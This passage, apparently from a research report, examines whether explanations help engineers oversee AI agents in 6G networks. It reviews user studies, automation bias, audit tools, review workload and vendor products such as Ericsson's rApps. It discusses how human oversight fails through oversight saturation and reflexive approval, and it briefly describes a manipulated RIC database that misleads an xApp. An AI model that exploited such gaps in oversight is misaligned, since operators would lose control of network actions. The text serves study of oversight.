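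*AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* finds that network researchers often add explanations without tying them to an operational decision. The survey recommends explanations that also show how uncertain a prediction is and how the consequences of predicting too high and too low differ. An engineer would need both pieces of information to judge whether overruling a prediction is worth the risk.

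### SHAP charts for fraud reviewers

The largest closely related experiment comes from fraud detection, where reviewers also judge a stream of model outputs based on tables of numbers. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from Feedzai's card payment data and four public datasets on credit, income and maternal health.

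Each participant saw the model's risk score and could look up the case's data. For some cases, the screen also showed a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest SHAP values and short phrases such as "Age value of 70 is high". These values came from one of eight versions of SHAP. The other cases had no explanation and served as the control. The participant then chose "risk" or "no risk" and reported how confident they were.

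The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct decision with and without an explanation. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both cases.

| Version of SHAP | Odds ratio, correct decision | Odds ratio, higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 |
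| Baseline of average values | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Each missing input drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 |

No version changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and none reliably shortened the reviews. Participants' confidence rose clearly with the conditional, counterfactual and average-baseline versions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the rise as consistent, but its size varied widely. The odds ratio was only 1.02 for the version that draws missing values uniformly from a range. Participants were most likely to call the zero-baseline version confusing, although it had done best on the deletion test.

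The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of explanations on accuracy. For the version in the table's last row, the published standard error implies a plausible range of odds ratios from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80 percent of the time without explanations, they would be right about 77 to 87 percent of the time with them, and a change to either end of that range would matter to an operator.

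Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy as a sign of automation bias. The warning is reasonable, but they don't report how often people overruled wrong scores and how often they overruled right ones. People may have accepted more of the model's errors, or they may have made the same decisions and felt surer of them. The difference matters in a NOC, although greater confidence alone could still do harm, because an engineer who is surer of a wrong decision may be less likely to pass the ticket to a specialist.

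They also found that people were more likely to decide wrongly the further the model's score was from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). We would expect this if people mostly relied on the score, though some cases may have been hard for both the model and the reviewer.

### SHAP charts for students

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) resembles work on an alarm queue more closely in one respect, because participants saw only alerts, meaning positive predictions, and had to decide whether each was correct. However, the alerts were predictions that a person earned more than $50,000 a year or predictions about a pupil's performance in mathematics, and most of the 159 participants were students.

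In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten income predictions, first without and then with a SHAP chart. They were right 59 percent of the time before seeing the chart and 61 percent after. An equivalence test showed that the two figures were equivalent to within 5 percentage points, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. Mental effort, measured on separate cases, also stayed the same, at about 4.8 on a nine-point scale.

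In the second experiment, 57 people saw 14 predictions about pupils, half with charts and half without. There was no significant difference here either, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

The charts did change which inputs people considered. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without a chart mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw a chart that gave absences a high score. Weerts and colleagues found no case in which a chart made people overlook an input they would otherwise have considered. In the first experiment, though, participants relied more on the input values and the model's confidence score than on the chart. Drawing attention to an input doesn't help people catch a wrong decision if they can't tell whether that input should have mattered.

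The participants in the experiment were undergraduates who guessed strangers' incomes from five facts, and they had little relevant expertise. A tier 2 specialist may have relevant knowledge that the explanation doesn't include, such as that a stadium emptied an hour before "number of active users" appeared at the top of a chart. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about specialists and somewhat better evidence about new staff.

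### Explanation styles for security analysts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested people whose work resembles that of NOC staff. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. An AI system made a recommendation for each alert and supported it in one of four ways. One of these, the hybrid version, showed a confidence bar with further reasoning that participants could open.

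| | Confidence bar | Written reasons | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

This is the best result for explanations in alert handling, and participants took around 20 seconds per alert on average. Counterfactuals improved accuracy over the confidence bar by 13 percentage points but took the most effort, which would add up over a shift. Participants read the written reasons fastest, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically, which is worrying for assistants that operators use to train new staff.

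The evidence is thin, however. Each style covered 96 decisions, so the difference between 65 and 82 percent is about 16 alerts. No participant worked without AI advice, and Rajhans doesn't report how often people rejected the advice when it was wrong. If most of the advice was right, a more persuasive explanation would have raised accuracy by making people follow the advice more often. Rajhans calls the changed decisions in the hybrid condition "justified", but defines the term to include every change, even from right to wrong. Rajhans, the only author, works at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks and describes the findings as preliminary.

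Microsoft's trial of its Security Copilot also doesn't show what explanations contributed, because it compared having an assistant with having none. According to the survey of alert screening, 149 novices worked 26 percent faster and 7 percent more accurately with the assistant. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and participants knew whether they had it.

### Factory workers and radiologists

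The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from image inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes two randomised experiments with professionals in this work. It reports how often they followed the AI's correct predictions and how often they overruled its wrong ones.

In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, and half of them added a heatmap that marked where the AI system suspected a defect. In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap. The table reports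 balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and the accuracy on images without one.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Right AI outputs overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Difference between the two rates | 79.9 points | 95.5 points | 30.1 points | 32.9 points |
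| Balanced accuracy of the people | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

In the factory study, workers with heatmaps caught more of the AI system's errors and rejected fewer of its correct outputs than workers without them. Nearly three quarters of those with heatmaps did better than the AI system alone. Workers took about 5 seconds per image with or without heatmaps.

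The radiologists also became more accurate, but for a different reason. With heatmaps, they overruled fewer right outputs and fewer wrong ones, as one would expect if the heatmaps mainly made them more willing to follow the AI system. Their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, measured by the difference between the two overruling rates, hardly improved. Senoner and colleagues conclude that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only in the factory.

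Following the AI system more often worked well for the radiologists because it was right on about 45 of the 50 images. With heatmaps, each radiologist wrongly rejected its answer more than four fewer times on average, while about one additional error was missed for every three radiologists. Following the system more often would backfire if it became less accurate, for instance after a change of equipment. An operator that wants people to act as a safeguard then would learn more from the 50.8 percent than from the gain in accuracy.

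The published accuracy figures imply that the AI system was wrong on only about 5 images in each experiment, so one misleading image could shift either catch rate considerably. Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for the fall among radiologists, which may be due to chance. In both experiments, 14 percent of the images showed a defect or lesion, a higher share than these professionals normally see.

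### Which features of the task might explain the difference?

A heatmap on a circuit board shows the worker where to look, and the worker can see there whether the AI system is right. If the marked component is present and undamaged, the system is wrong, and the worker can tell without understanding the model. A SHAP chart ranks values that the fraud reviewer could already look up. If the chart shows that the size of a payment raised the score, the reviewer can confirm that the payment was large, but not whether the cardholder made it.

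The X-rays fall in between. A heatmap also marks a place in the image, but lung lesions can be small and hard to recognise. Someone who looks at the marked area and is still unsure may take the mark itself as evidence.

The workers with heatmaps also had more information. The score indicated only that a board might be faulty, and the heatmap added the location. Senoner and colleagues argue that the heatmap contains no extra information from the AI system's point of view, but it does give the worker extra information. People recruited online, who had no factory experience, gained 6.3 percentage points in balanced accuracy from the heatmaps, nearly as much as the factory workers' 7.7. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing the location, not from comparing the model's reasoning with expert knowledge.

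No experiment has varied these features one at a time. The studies also differ in who took part, how accurate the AI system was and how many of its outputs were wrong, any of which could affect the results. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that explanations help only where the AI system outperforms people working alone. Neither the factory nor the X-ray experiment can test this condition, because neither included people working without AI support.

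If explanations help by letting people check a decision, they are more promising for some network tasks than others. An explanation that names a port with a rising error counter, or one line in a log, points the engineer to evidence independent of the model. A chart that attributes an alarm to "traffic volume" gives the engineer less to check. When the slicing agent divides resource blocks, the engineer may have nothing to check at the time, because the right division depends on traffic that hasn't arrived yet.

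### Automation bias and the timing of advice

People can also over-rely on an AI system when they see its answer before they examine the evidence. An engineer who reads "antenna fault" before opening the measurements may look only for signs of that fault. Kraft and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often followed an AI's suggestions, even wrong ones, unless the interface made them stop and think first.

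Kraft and colleagues tested how the timing of AI help affected eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. The professionals worked alone, with an AI system that gave only its answers, or with a transparent version that also showed feature attributions, confidence scores and the decision threshold. They received the help either from the start or as a check after doing their own scoring. When the help came as a check, they did about 30 percent better, at the median, at finding individual events with the transparent version than with the answers-only version.

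The later check took longer, and most participants preferred to have help from the start. A tier 2 specialist with an hour for a ticket could form a diagnosis before seeing the AI system's. Surveillance staff with a full queue could not do that for every alarm, but they could for a sample.

The study had only eight participants. The transparent version also combined several aids, so the attributions may not have caused the improvement. People might have been able to identify which events to recheck from a confidence score alone. One of the study's reference standards was also the clinical standard used to train the AI system, so people could improve against that standard just by moving closer to the AI system's answers.

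A more transparent model can also make people worse at finding errors. Weerts and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see a model's inner workings were less able to detect its mistakes on unusual cases. Kraft and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, though distraction by the extra detail could have the same effect. Operators that choose a decision tree or a linear model may therefore not avoid this problem.

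### Finding flaws before deployment

Experts with more time have used explanations to find a different kind of error, in which a model has learned something other than what its designers intended. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduces Trustee, a tool that checks for this error. It takes a trained model and its training data and produces a surrogate decision tree and a report on the tree.

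A misleading tree would be worse than none, so the tree Trustee produces must usually give the same answer as the model, and it must be small enough for an expert to read. Jacobs and colleagues measure the agreement with an F1 score that treats the model's outputs as correct. Because slightly different data can produce a different tree, the software builds several candidates and keeps the one that agrees most often with the others.

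An expert then looks for three warning signs in the tree and the report:

- The model has taken a shortcut, meaning that it reaches the right answer through an easy clue that has little to do with the task.
- It relies on a coincidence in the training data.
- It fails on data unlike the data it was trained on.

Jacobs and colleagues applied the tool to published network-security models with public code and data, and reported that it could expose all three problems. High accuracy on test data had not ruled out these problems, because test data often contain the same clues as the training data.

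One possible example is the flow sequence number, which kept appearing in VoTE-XAI's explanations of 5G intrusion alerts. If this number reflects the order in which the testbed recorded traffic, the classifier may have learned when each attack took place, which would not help it detect attacks in a live network.

An engineer on shift would have little chance of noticing such a flaw. The engineer sees one alert at a time and has no reason to suspect a correct one, even if the model reached it by a shortcut. The pattern appears only across many decisions, so Jacobs and colleagues consider methods that explain single outputs, such as SHAP, unsuitable for finding it. Recognising a shortcut also requires knowing how the training data was produced, and the engineer may not have access to that data. An engineer who did spot the problem could only overrule the alert, while a developer can remove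 the misleading input and retrain the model before deployment.

Trustee is therefore better evidence for audits before deployment than for explanations in the alarm queue. Jacobs and colleagues demonstrated that experts can use its trees to find flaws in a model, but this was a demonstration rather than an experiment like those with reviewers and radiologists. It doesn't show how many flaws experts would miss, how often they would suspect a sound model, or how well they would do without the trees. Nadeem and colleagues walk developers through a similar search for misleading inputs in a network-attack detector, and include cases in which the explanations could lead a developer to the wrong conclusion.

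Jacobs and colleagues point out that finding one shortcut is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but finding none doesn't prove that it can. The method also needs a tree that imitates the model well, which Fiandrino and colleagues could not get for their slicing agents. An audit applies only to the version that the experts examined, so an operator that retrains its detector every month would have to repeat the audit each time.

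## Where do explanations fall short for human oversight of a network?

An explanation can help an engineer spot an agent's mistake, but oversight also requires time to act and the means to change the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight also include these powers.

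### Approval, interruption and review

An operator can have engineers approve each action before it takes effect, supervise a running system and interrupt it if necessary, or review its actions afterwards. The speed of the control loop limits which of these are possible, and therefore which explanations are useful.

| Arrangement | Decisions it suits | Explanations that can arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
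| Approval before an action | Weekly parameter changes, new rApp policies, proposed fixes for a ticket | Attributions, counterfactuals and digital-twin tests of the one proposal |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | rApps that act every few minutes; an xApp as a whole, but not its single actions | Summaries of recent behaviour; forecasts set against measured KPIs |
| Review afterwards | Any decision, including those of xApps and radio nodes | Any method, if the log holds the inputs and the model version |

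Approval works only where the network can wait for an answer, and it needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. If the software goes ahead after ten minutes of silence, the operator has supervision, even if the procedure calls it approval. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* therefore recommends that the component that generates a proposal have no authority to carry it out.

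*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) defines each level of autonomy by the tools a system may read from, the tools it may use to make changes, and the checks it cannot bypass, such as approval. The survey finds fairly strong evidence for systems that retrieve data and diagnose faults, but much less for systems that change configurations, where approval is most needed.

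An engineer can interrupt a fast agent but cannot stop an individual decision in time. The slicing agent acts about four times a second, so it makes about 480 decisions while an engineer spends two minutes on one explanation. A running summary is more useful here, because the engineer has to decide whether to pause the agent and hand the cell to a simpler controller.

An explanation method can be fast on average and still deliver some explanations late. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* asks researchers to report how long the slowest 1 percent of predictions take, because a late prediction describes a network that has already changed. Late explanations have the same problem. If a system explains four decisions a second and 1 percent of the explanations are late, that amounts to about 3,500 late explanations a day.

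Reviewing decisions afterwards removes the time limit but can only prevent later mistakes. Fentazi and Ksentini (2025), in *Explainable AI for autonomous management in 5G/6G networks*, propose explanations for this kind of review, so that people can audit the corrections a network makes on its own. How good an explanation has to be depends on the purpose of the review. Rossi and Zhang think post hoc explanations may be enough when an operator has to account for a decision to its business partners, but that proving legal compliance may require faithful explanations. They see this as a reason to build explanations into the model.

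### How many decisions can people review?

Reviewing 1,000 alarms a day at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, which is more than four eight-hour shifts, not counting breaks or repairs. Rajhans's participants spent about 20 seconds on each simulated alert. At that rate, the same number of alarms would take under six hours, so staffing depends heavily on how much checking a review includes.

A thousand alerts a day is high for some security teams. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a median of roughly 100 a day, with the largest organisations in that count approaching 1,000. Telecom volumes can be far higher. The software company Totogi (2026) reports that one unnamed operator had more than 1.2 million alarms a week. Spending two minutes on each would fill about 700 shifts a day. Totogi claims to have cut the noise by 97 percent. If that means 97 percent fewer alarms, the rest would still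 fill about 21 shifts a day.

Many of those alarms share a cause. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) describes how a NOC sees a storm of alarms and has to name the one resource that caused them. Two hundred alarms from a failed power supply need only one decision, so grouping them saves more time than reading each one faster. But grouping can also hide a fault. In IBM's *Staying connected*, a NOC manager at a Nordic operator recalls that when a base station went down, staff made one alarm the master ticket and ignored the others until they had fixed the failure, which risked missing the root cause. An explanation of the master alarm would not have shown whether the others belonged with it.

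The operator can also have people review only some of the decisions. Suppose software decides which of 1,000 alarms become trouble tickets, and 100 of its decisions are wrong. The figures below are invented.

| Decisions that engineers review | Time | Wrong decisions among them |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 33.3 hours | 100 |
| The 200 least certain | 6.7 hours | 60 |
| The 200 that affect the most customers | 6.7 hours | 20 |
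| The 200 least certain, plus 50 at random from the rest | 8.3 hours | About 62 |

Selecting by uncertainty saves almost 27 hours a day and leaves 40 wrong decisions unseen. Those are the ones the software was confident about. A faulty counter can cause exactly this kind of error, because its readings may look normal to the model. Selecting by the number of customers finds only 20 errors if errors are spread evenly, though they may be the costliest ones. An operator could combine the two:

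priority = (chance that the decision is wrong) × (harm if it is wrong)

If each decision's score is its chance of error multiplied by the number of customers affected, a decision with a 5 percent chance of error that affects 10,000 customers scores 500. One with a 40 percent chance that affects 200 customers scores 80, so it is reviewed later. A decision about a rural cell with 50 customers might never reach the top of the list, even if that cell provides the only coverage for an emergency call.

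Engineers' past practice can also distort a ranking. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) cites work by Asres and colleagues that predicts how likely an alarm is to become a trouble ticket. If engineers seldom opened tickets for one kind of fault, a model trained on their tickets would rank that fault low, so engineers would not see it.

The saving also depends on how well the software's confidence separates its right decisions from its wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's. At 1,000 alarms a day and two minutes per alarm, that difference would add more than three hours of review a day. The systems weren't telecom products, but an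 operator that compared two detectors on accuracy alone could also choose the one that needs more review.

The random sample in the table's last row finds few errors on any one day, but over time it shows how often the software is wrong in the decisions that the selection rule skips. After 20 days, engineers would have checked 1,000 of these decisions and found about 50 errors, enough to estimate the error rate at 5 percent, give or take 1.4 points. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) requires such forced sampling in its proposed system, along with a log of every case the software handled alone. The paper presents its main claim, that data about the working environment can predict when reviewers will do worse, as a hypothesis still to be tested.

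Without some selection of what reaches reviewers, review may become a formality. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for cases where a system produces more than people can check and they start approving by reflex. This can happen long before any failure gets through, and an operator that counts only approvals would not notice it.

### A faithful explanation of a wrong reallocation

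Suppose the broadband slice has 36 resource blocks, the sensor slice 3 and the low-delay slice 11. The agent moves 5 blocks from the low-delay slice to the broadband slice, which leaves the low-delay slice with 6 blocks when it needs 9 tonight. An attribution method gives the highest scores to heavy broadband demand and an empty low-delay buffer. Assume that the agent reads the KPIs directly and that these two inputs did determine its action, so the explanation is faithful.

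The buffer was not empty, however. Its counter had failed 40 seconds earlier, and the software had been filling in zeros. An attribution method takes the inputs as given, so the chart looks the same whether a zero is real or replaces a missing value. Someone could also falsify the readings. Lu and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers manipulated a shared database on the near-real-time RIC, which reduced the accuracy of an xApp that classifies interference. An explanation computed from that database would use the same false values.

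Even with a working counter, the agent might have made the same move because its reward uses the slice's average buffer size. If 19 devices have empty buffers and a factory robot has 100 kilobytes waiting, the average is only 5 kilobytes. The explanation would show an engineer that the average was low, but not that the robot had data waiting. Attribution can show how an agent pursued its objective, but a person needs to read the service agreement to check whether that objective matches what the operator promised the customer.

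An agent's action may also be sound when the agent chooses it but become unsound when another application changes the network. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* gives a hypothetical case in which an energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, one of the frequency channels a cell uses, because traffic is low. A capacity controller then predicts a rise in demand, so switching off the carrier is no longer acceptable, although neither model has made an error. The paper proposes a separate layer of software that rechecks each action before it takes effect. In this case, it would lower the carrier's power instead of switching it off. Separate explanations of the two controllers could both be accurate and still omit the conflict. Lu and colleagues note that conflicts also arise between an xApp and the policies of an rApp, so the engineer may have to check both.

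A neighbouring cell uses the same frequencies. The 5 blocks were often idle in the low-delay slice, but now they carry broadband traffic that interferes with that cell's users. If the agent has no input from the neighbouring cell, no attribution can include the cell.

The engineer who discovers all this will want to undo the move. The agent can return the blocks at its next decision, a quarter of a second later, but packets that missed their deadline will still be late, and the robot may already have stopped. Other changes are harder to reverse. An explanation of why the agent acted would not show whether its action can be reversed, and the paper on control loops leaves open how software should classify actions by reversibility when the decision is made.

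### What does an engineer need besides the reason?

*AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* argues that explanations in networking are mainly meant to enable action. When a predicted KPI gets worse, the engineer or controller has to know which setting to adjust, such as transmit power, scheduling weights, handover parameters, a slice's resources or a route. An attribution to "number of active users" gives the engineer nothing to adjust. The survey recommends that researchers provide uncertainty estimates, show how the prediction responds to controllable settings, and separate the inputs the network measured from those the software inferred, which would have been enough to expose the zeros in the buffer reading.

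For the reallocation, a screen built along these lines might show the following invented entries.

| Information | Entry on the screen |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Buffer value filled in, last measured 40 seconds ago; low-delay slice may need 4 to 12 blocks |
| Expected KPI effect | Broadband bitrate up 10%; low-delay slice stays under 10 milliseconds |
| Available alternative | Move 2 blocks, leaving the low-delay slice with 9 |
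| Rollback | Restore 36, 3 and 11 blocks; takes under a second |
| Authority | The engineer on shift may restore the blocks and pause the agent in this cell |

The expected effect gives the engineer something specific to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error, because they had run generic checks instead of gathering evidence that would reveal them. In a network, an engineer might likewise confirm that the cell is up and no alarms are active without measuring delay on the low-delay slice.

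The authority to intervene is easy to leave out because it depends on staffing and contracts. If the engineer has to call an xApp's supplier to stop the xApp, a good explanation helps them understand the problem but doesn't let them stop it themselves. Rossi and Zhang say that trust in a machine depends both on understanding it and on directability, meaning how easily a person can control or influence it when something goes wrong.

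*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* suggests storing part of this information with every decision:

d = (a, α, δ)

Here a is the action, α is the set of assumptions that must hold for it to be safe, and δ is the set of resources, limits and other control functions it depends on. For the reallocation, α would include a fresh buffer reading and a low-delay demand of at most 6 blocks, and δ would include the energy controller. Software could then block the action when an assumption fails, without waiting for an engineer.

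A neural network doesn't come with a list of its assumptions. The paper proposes to assemble one from the operator's own rules, a record of the conditions at the time, the model's behaviour in use, and approximations from explanation methods. An attribution that ranks the buffer first would at least identify the buffer reading as one the software should check. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how complete such lists would be.

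### Would limits and rollback protect the network better?

There is a good argument for putting the effort into safeguards that need neither a faithful explanation nor an alert engineer. A hard limit of 9 blocks for the low-delay slice would have stopped the reallocation at once, whatever the reason for it. Automatic rollback could have restored the blocks after two seconds of excessive delay, while an engineer was still reading the explanation. In a staged rollout, the operator would have tested the agent in a few cells before using it in hundreds.

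Some results in Lu and colleagues' survey support this argument. In one study of slicing in Open RAN, agents trained with explicit limits on service violations committed fewer violations during training. The study compared training methods, so it doesn't show whether limits work better than giving engineers explanations. But the evidence that explanations help people catch wrong decisions is weak, so an operator that can afford only one safeguard should probably start with limits.

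Each safeguard can miss problems, though. Automatic rollback won't start if the KPI that triggers it is the failed buffer counter. Staged rollout misses rare failures. If a policy fails in one cell in a hundred, a trial in 5 cells has a 95 percent chance of finding no problem. An operator can also run the new agent in shadow, where it receives live data while the old controller keeps running the network. As Lu and colleagues point out, this can't show how the agent's actions would have affected the network, because the agent never carried them out.

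Hard limits protect only against problems their designers foresaw, and they reduce usable capacity. If the low-delay slice used 4 blocks on a typical night, a floor of 9 would leave 5 idle, a tenth of the cell's 50. A floor of 6 would leave only 2 idle, but it would have allowed the reallocation that harmed the robot.

The best argument for explanations is that somebody has to choose between 6 and 9. Lu and colleagues describe an rApp for radio coverage that lets operators set how much risk it takes according to their confidence in its model. Operators can do this sensibly only if they have grounds for that confidence. Lu and colleagues also cite a study that used formal verification to test thresholds for an xApp that switches cells off. The method can show how much availability is lost for a given energy saving in a simplified model of the xApp, but people still have to decide whether the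 saving justifies the loss.

Suppose the agent hits the 9-block floor 400 times a night. The count doesn't show whether the floor is too high or the agent is wrong. If attributions show that the agent keeps reacting to a false buffer reading of zero, the buffer counter needs repair and the floor should stay. If they show that it reacts to a real drop in the factory's traffic after the late shift, the operator might lower the floor to 6 blocks between midnight and 5 a.m.

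This argument supports explanations for developers and performance teams more than for the engineer who has two minutes. Incident reports and trials in a digital twin are also alternatives to post hoc methods here, because they can justify a limit without explaining the model. A wrong explanation could also do more damage in this role than in the alarm queue, because an operator that relied on it to lower the floor would lose a protection that had been working every night.

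## How ready are these methods for telecom operators?

Researchers have tried most explanation methods only on recorded data or in emulators, but engineers already use products that include some of these methods. Ericsson sells Cognitive Software, a set of programs for designing and tuning networks. Ericsson's *How to boost AI driven network optimization* describes its Root Cause Reasoning feature as a way for users to understand each KPI's contribution, which is a form of attribution.

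In the table, a dash marks a stage with no known example.

| Method | Offline data | Emulator or simulator | Live trial | Product or operator's own tool | Measured benefit to engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Celfinet's 4G faults; 5G intrusion alerts | SHAP on the slicing agent, with little insight | — | Ericsson's Root Cause Reasoning (vendor claim) | — |
| Attention | Traffic forecasts; system logs | Vehicular slicing | — | — | — |
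| Counterfactuals | Intrusion alerts | SLA violations | — | — | — |
| Agent summaries | User scheduling on recorded radio channels | EXPLORA and SymbXRL on the slicing agent | — | — | — |
| Generated text | Optical-network predictions | Routing decisions | — | O2 Telefónica's assistant (operator's claim) | — |

A live trial here means engineers used the explanations while a real network was running. Celfinet's measurements came from a live network, but the team analysed them afterwards. Rezazadeh and colleagues used commercial 5G equipment, but with emulated phones. Vendors may have run live trials without publishing them.

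The last column is empty because network experts have only rated explanations. The experiments that measured people's decisions involved fraud reviewers, security analysts, radiologists and others outside telecom.

Counterfactuals could become more useful as operators build digital twins where they can test them. The Thai operator True says it simulates network changes in a twin before making them, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026). True does not claim to use the twin for counterfactual explanations.

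### What Ericsson's software explains

In its launch announcement, Ericsson promised operators "full explainability" for the actions its software recommends, which it described as showing teams the factors that contributed most to a problem (TelecomTV, *Ericsson launches Explainable AI in Cognitive Software*). A list of these factors is useful, but it is much less than a full explanation because it can't show whether the recommended action would work.

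In a later account of its rApps, Ericsson (2024) names two techniques. One explains the output of graph neural networks, which represent cells as points and the relations between neighbouring cells as links. It shows how important each link is, so an engineer can see which neighbours influenced a recommendation.

Ericsson claims that its way of assessing these explanations cuts the time needed to deploy them by up to 99 percent. Even if that's true, faster deployment isn't evidence that the link scores are faithful.

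The other technique is the Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one fixed value. The software can draw several sets of weights, run the same measurements through each and compare the results. If five draws give fault probabilities of 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, the average is 0.80 and the draws agree closely. Draws of 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00 have the same average but differ much more, so an engineer would have good reason to check that prediction first.

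Ericsson presents this as transparency. It helps an engineer decide what to review, but it doesn't show which KPIs led to the prediction. The draws can also all give the same wrong answer, for example when a failed counter reports an empty buffer and every draw uses that false zero.

Ericsson reported in 2024 that software with these techniques was running in 11 million cells under 120 commercial contracts. These figures don't measure how many engineers read the explanations or whether their decisions improved.

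Ericsson also says that operators can confidently make closed-loop changes "without human intervention", which it lists as a benefit. Explanations would then help an operator decide to stop having engineers review changes, after which nobody would read the explanations before a change took effect. An operator could reasonably make that decision after testing the software on many known faults. The transparency that Ericsson cites is a weaker reason, because people can become more confident in a model without getting better at spotting its errors.

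### Verizon's plan

In early November 2026, Verizon and Ericsson announced a nationwide rollout of the Ericsson Intelligent Controller, a platform for running rApps. According to the release on Investing News Network, Verizon "will also test and deploy" new rApps, including three from Ericsson that deal with anomalies. The table combines information from Ericsson's product pages and its *A-Z directory*.

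| rApp | What it does, according to Ericsson | Technique named | Listed as ready for trial | Listed as closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell Anomaly Detector | Finds and groups performance anomalies | Deep learning | Yes | No |
| Anomaly Root-Cause Explainer | Identifies causes and recommends actions | "Unsupervised techniques" | No | No |
| Anomaly General Optimizer | Adjusts cell parameters every week | Rules | No | No |

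The explainer examines the affected cell and its neighbours, and reports the main contributors to the poor performance. "Unsupervised" means the software looks for patterns without learning from faults whose causes people have labelled. Ericsson doesn't name the explanation method, so an engineer can't tell whether the contributors are SHAP values, correlations or something else, or which known weaknesses to watch for. The reported contributors also concern the cell's problem rather than the detector's output.

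Ericsson claims that the detector was 92 to 98 percent accurate in field tests and matches a senior engineer's analysis. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many cells had faults. If 20 of 1,000 cells are faulty, a detector that never raises an alarm is 98 percent accurate. One that classifies 95 percent of both faulty and healthy cells correctly would catch 19 faults and raise 49 false alarms. Nearly three quarters of its alarms would then lead the explainer to give a root cause for a fault that doesn't exist.

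The optimizer may need no post hoc explanation, since engineers can read its rules. But even a readable rule can produce the wrong change if the diagnosis is wrong. The product pages don't make clear how much of the work the optimizer does alone. Ericsson advertises the process as fully automatic but lists the product as not closed loop, which may mean a person or another program has to apply the changes.

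The release reports throughput gains of up to 8.9 percent on the downlink and up to 8 percent on the uplink, but these come from the AAS Cell Shaper, a separate rApp that uses reinforcement learning to adjust antenna coverage. Verizon has announced no results for the explainer. To find out whether it helps, Verizon would have to compare engineers' diagnoses with and without it, because better throughput could come from any of the rApps.

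Another vendor, AirHop, sells a similar product. Ericsson's *AirHop Auptim® Root Cause Analysis rApp* describes software that takes the "signature" of an anomaly from AirHop's detector and guides the operations team in fixing it. AirHop says this shortens repairs, but the page includes no figures.

Both vendors offer advice on what to do about an anomaly, which meets a need researchers have also identified. Isaac and Isaac (2025) argue that existing explanation methods may hint at which features influence an anomaly, but don't produce general rules that an expert can assess. They propose a system that maps patterns of anomalies to rules for action. An engineer could check such a rule against many past faults before relying on it, which is harder when each alarm gets a new recommendation.

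Ericsson is also working with the Australian operator Telstra on the reliability of the knowledge behind automated decisions, through a working group announced in October 2026. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (17-23 Oct 2026)* (2026) reports that Telstra's chief architect wants a shared understanding of how much confidence the knowledge behind each decision deserves. The group plans to share its findings through industry bodies such as TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers.

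### How many operators can support their confidence?

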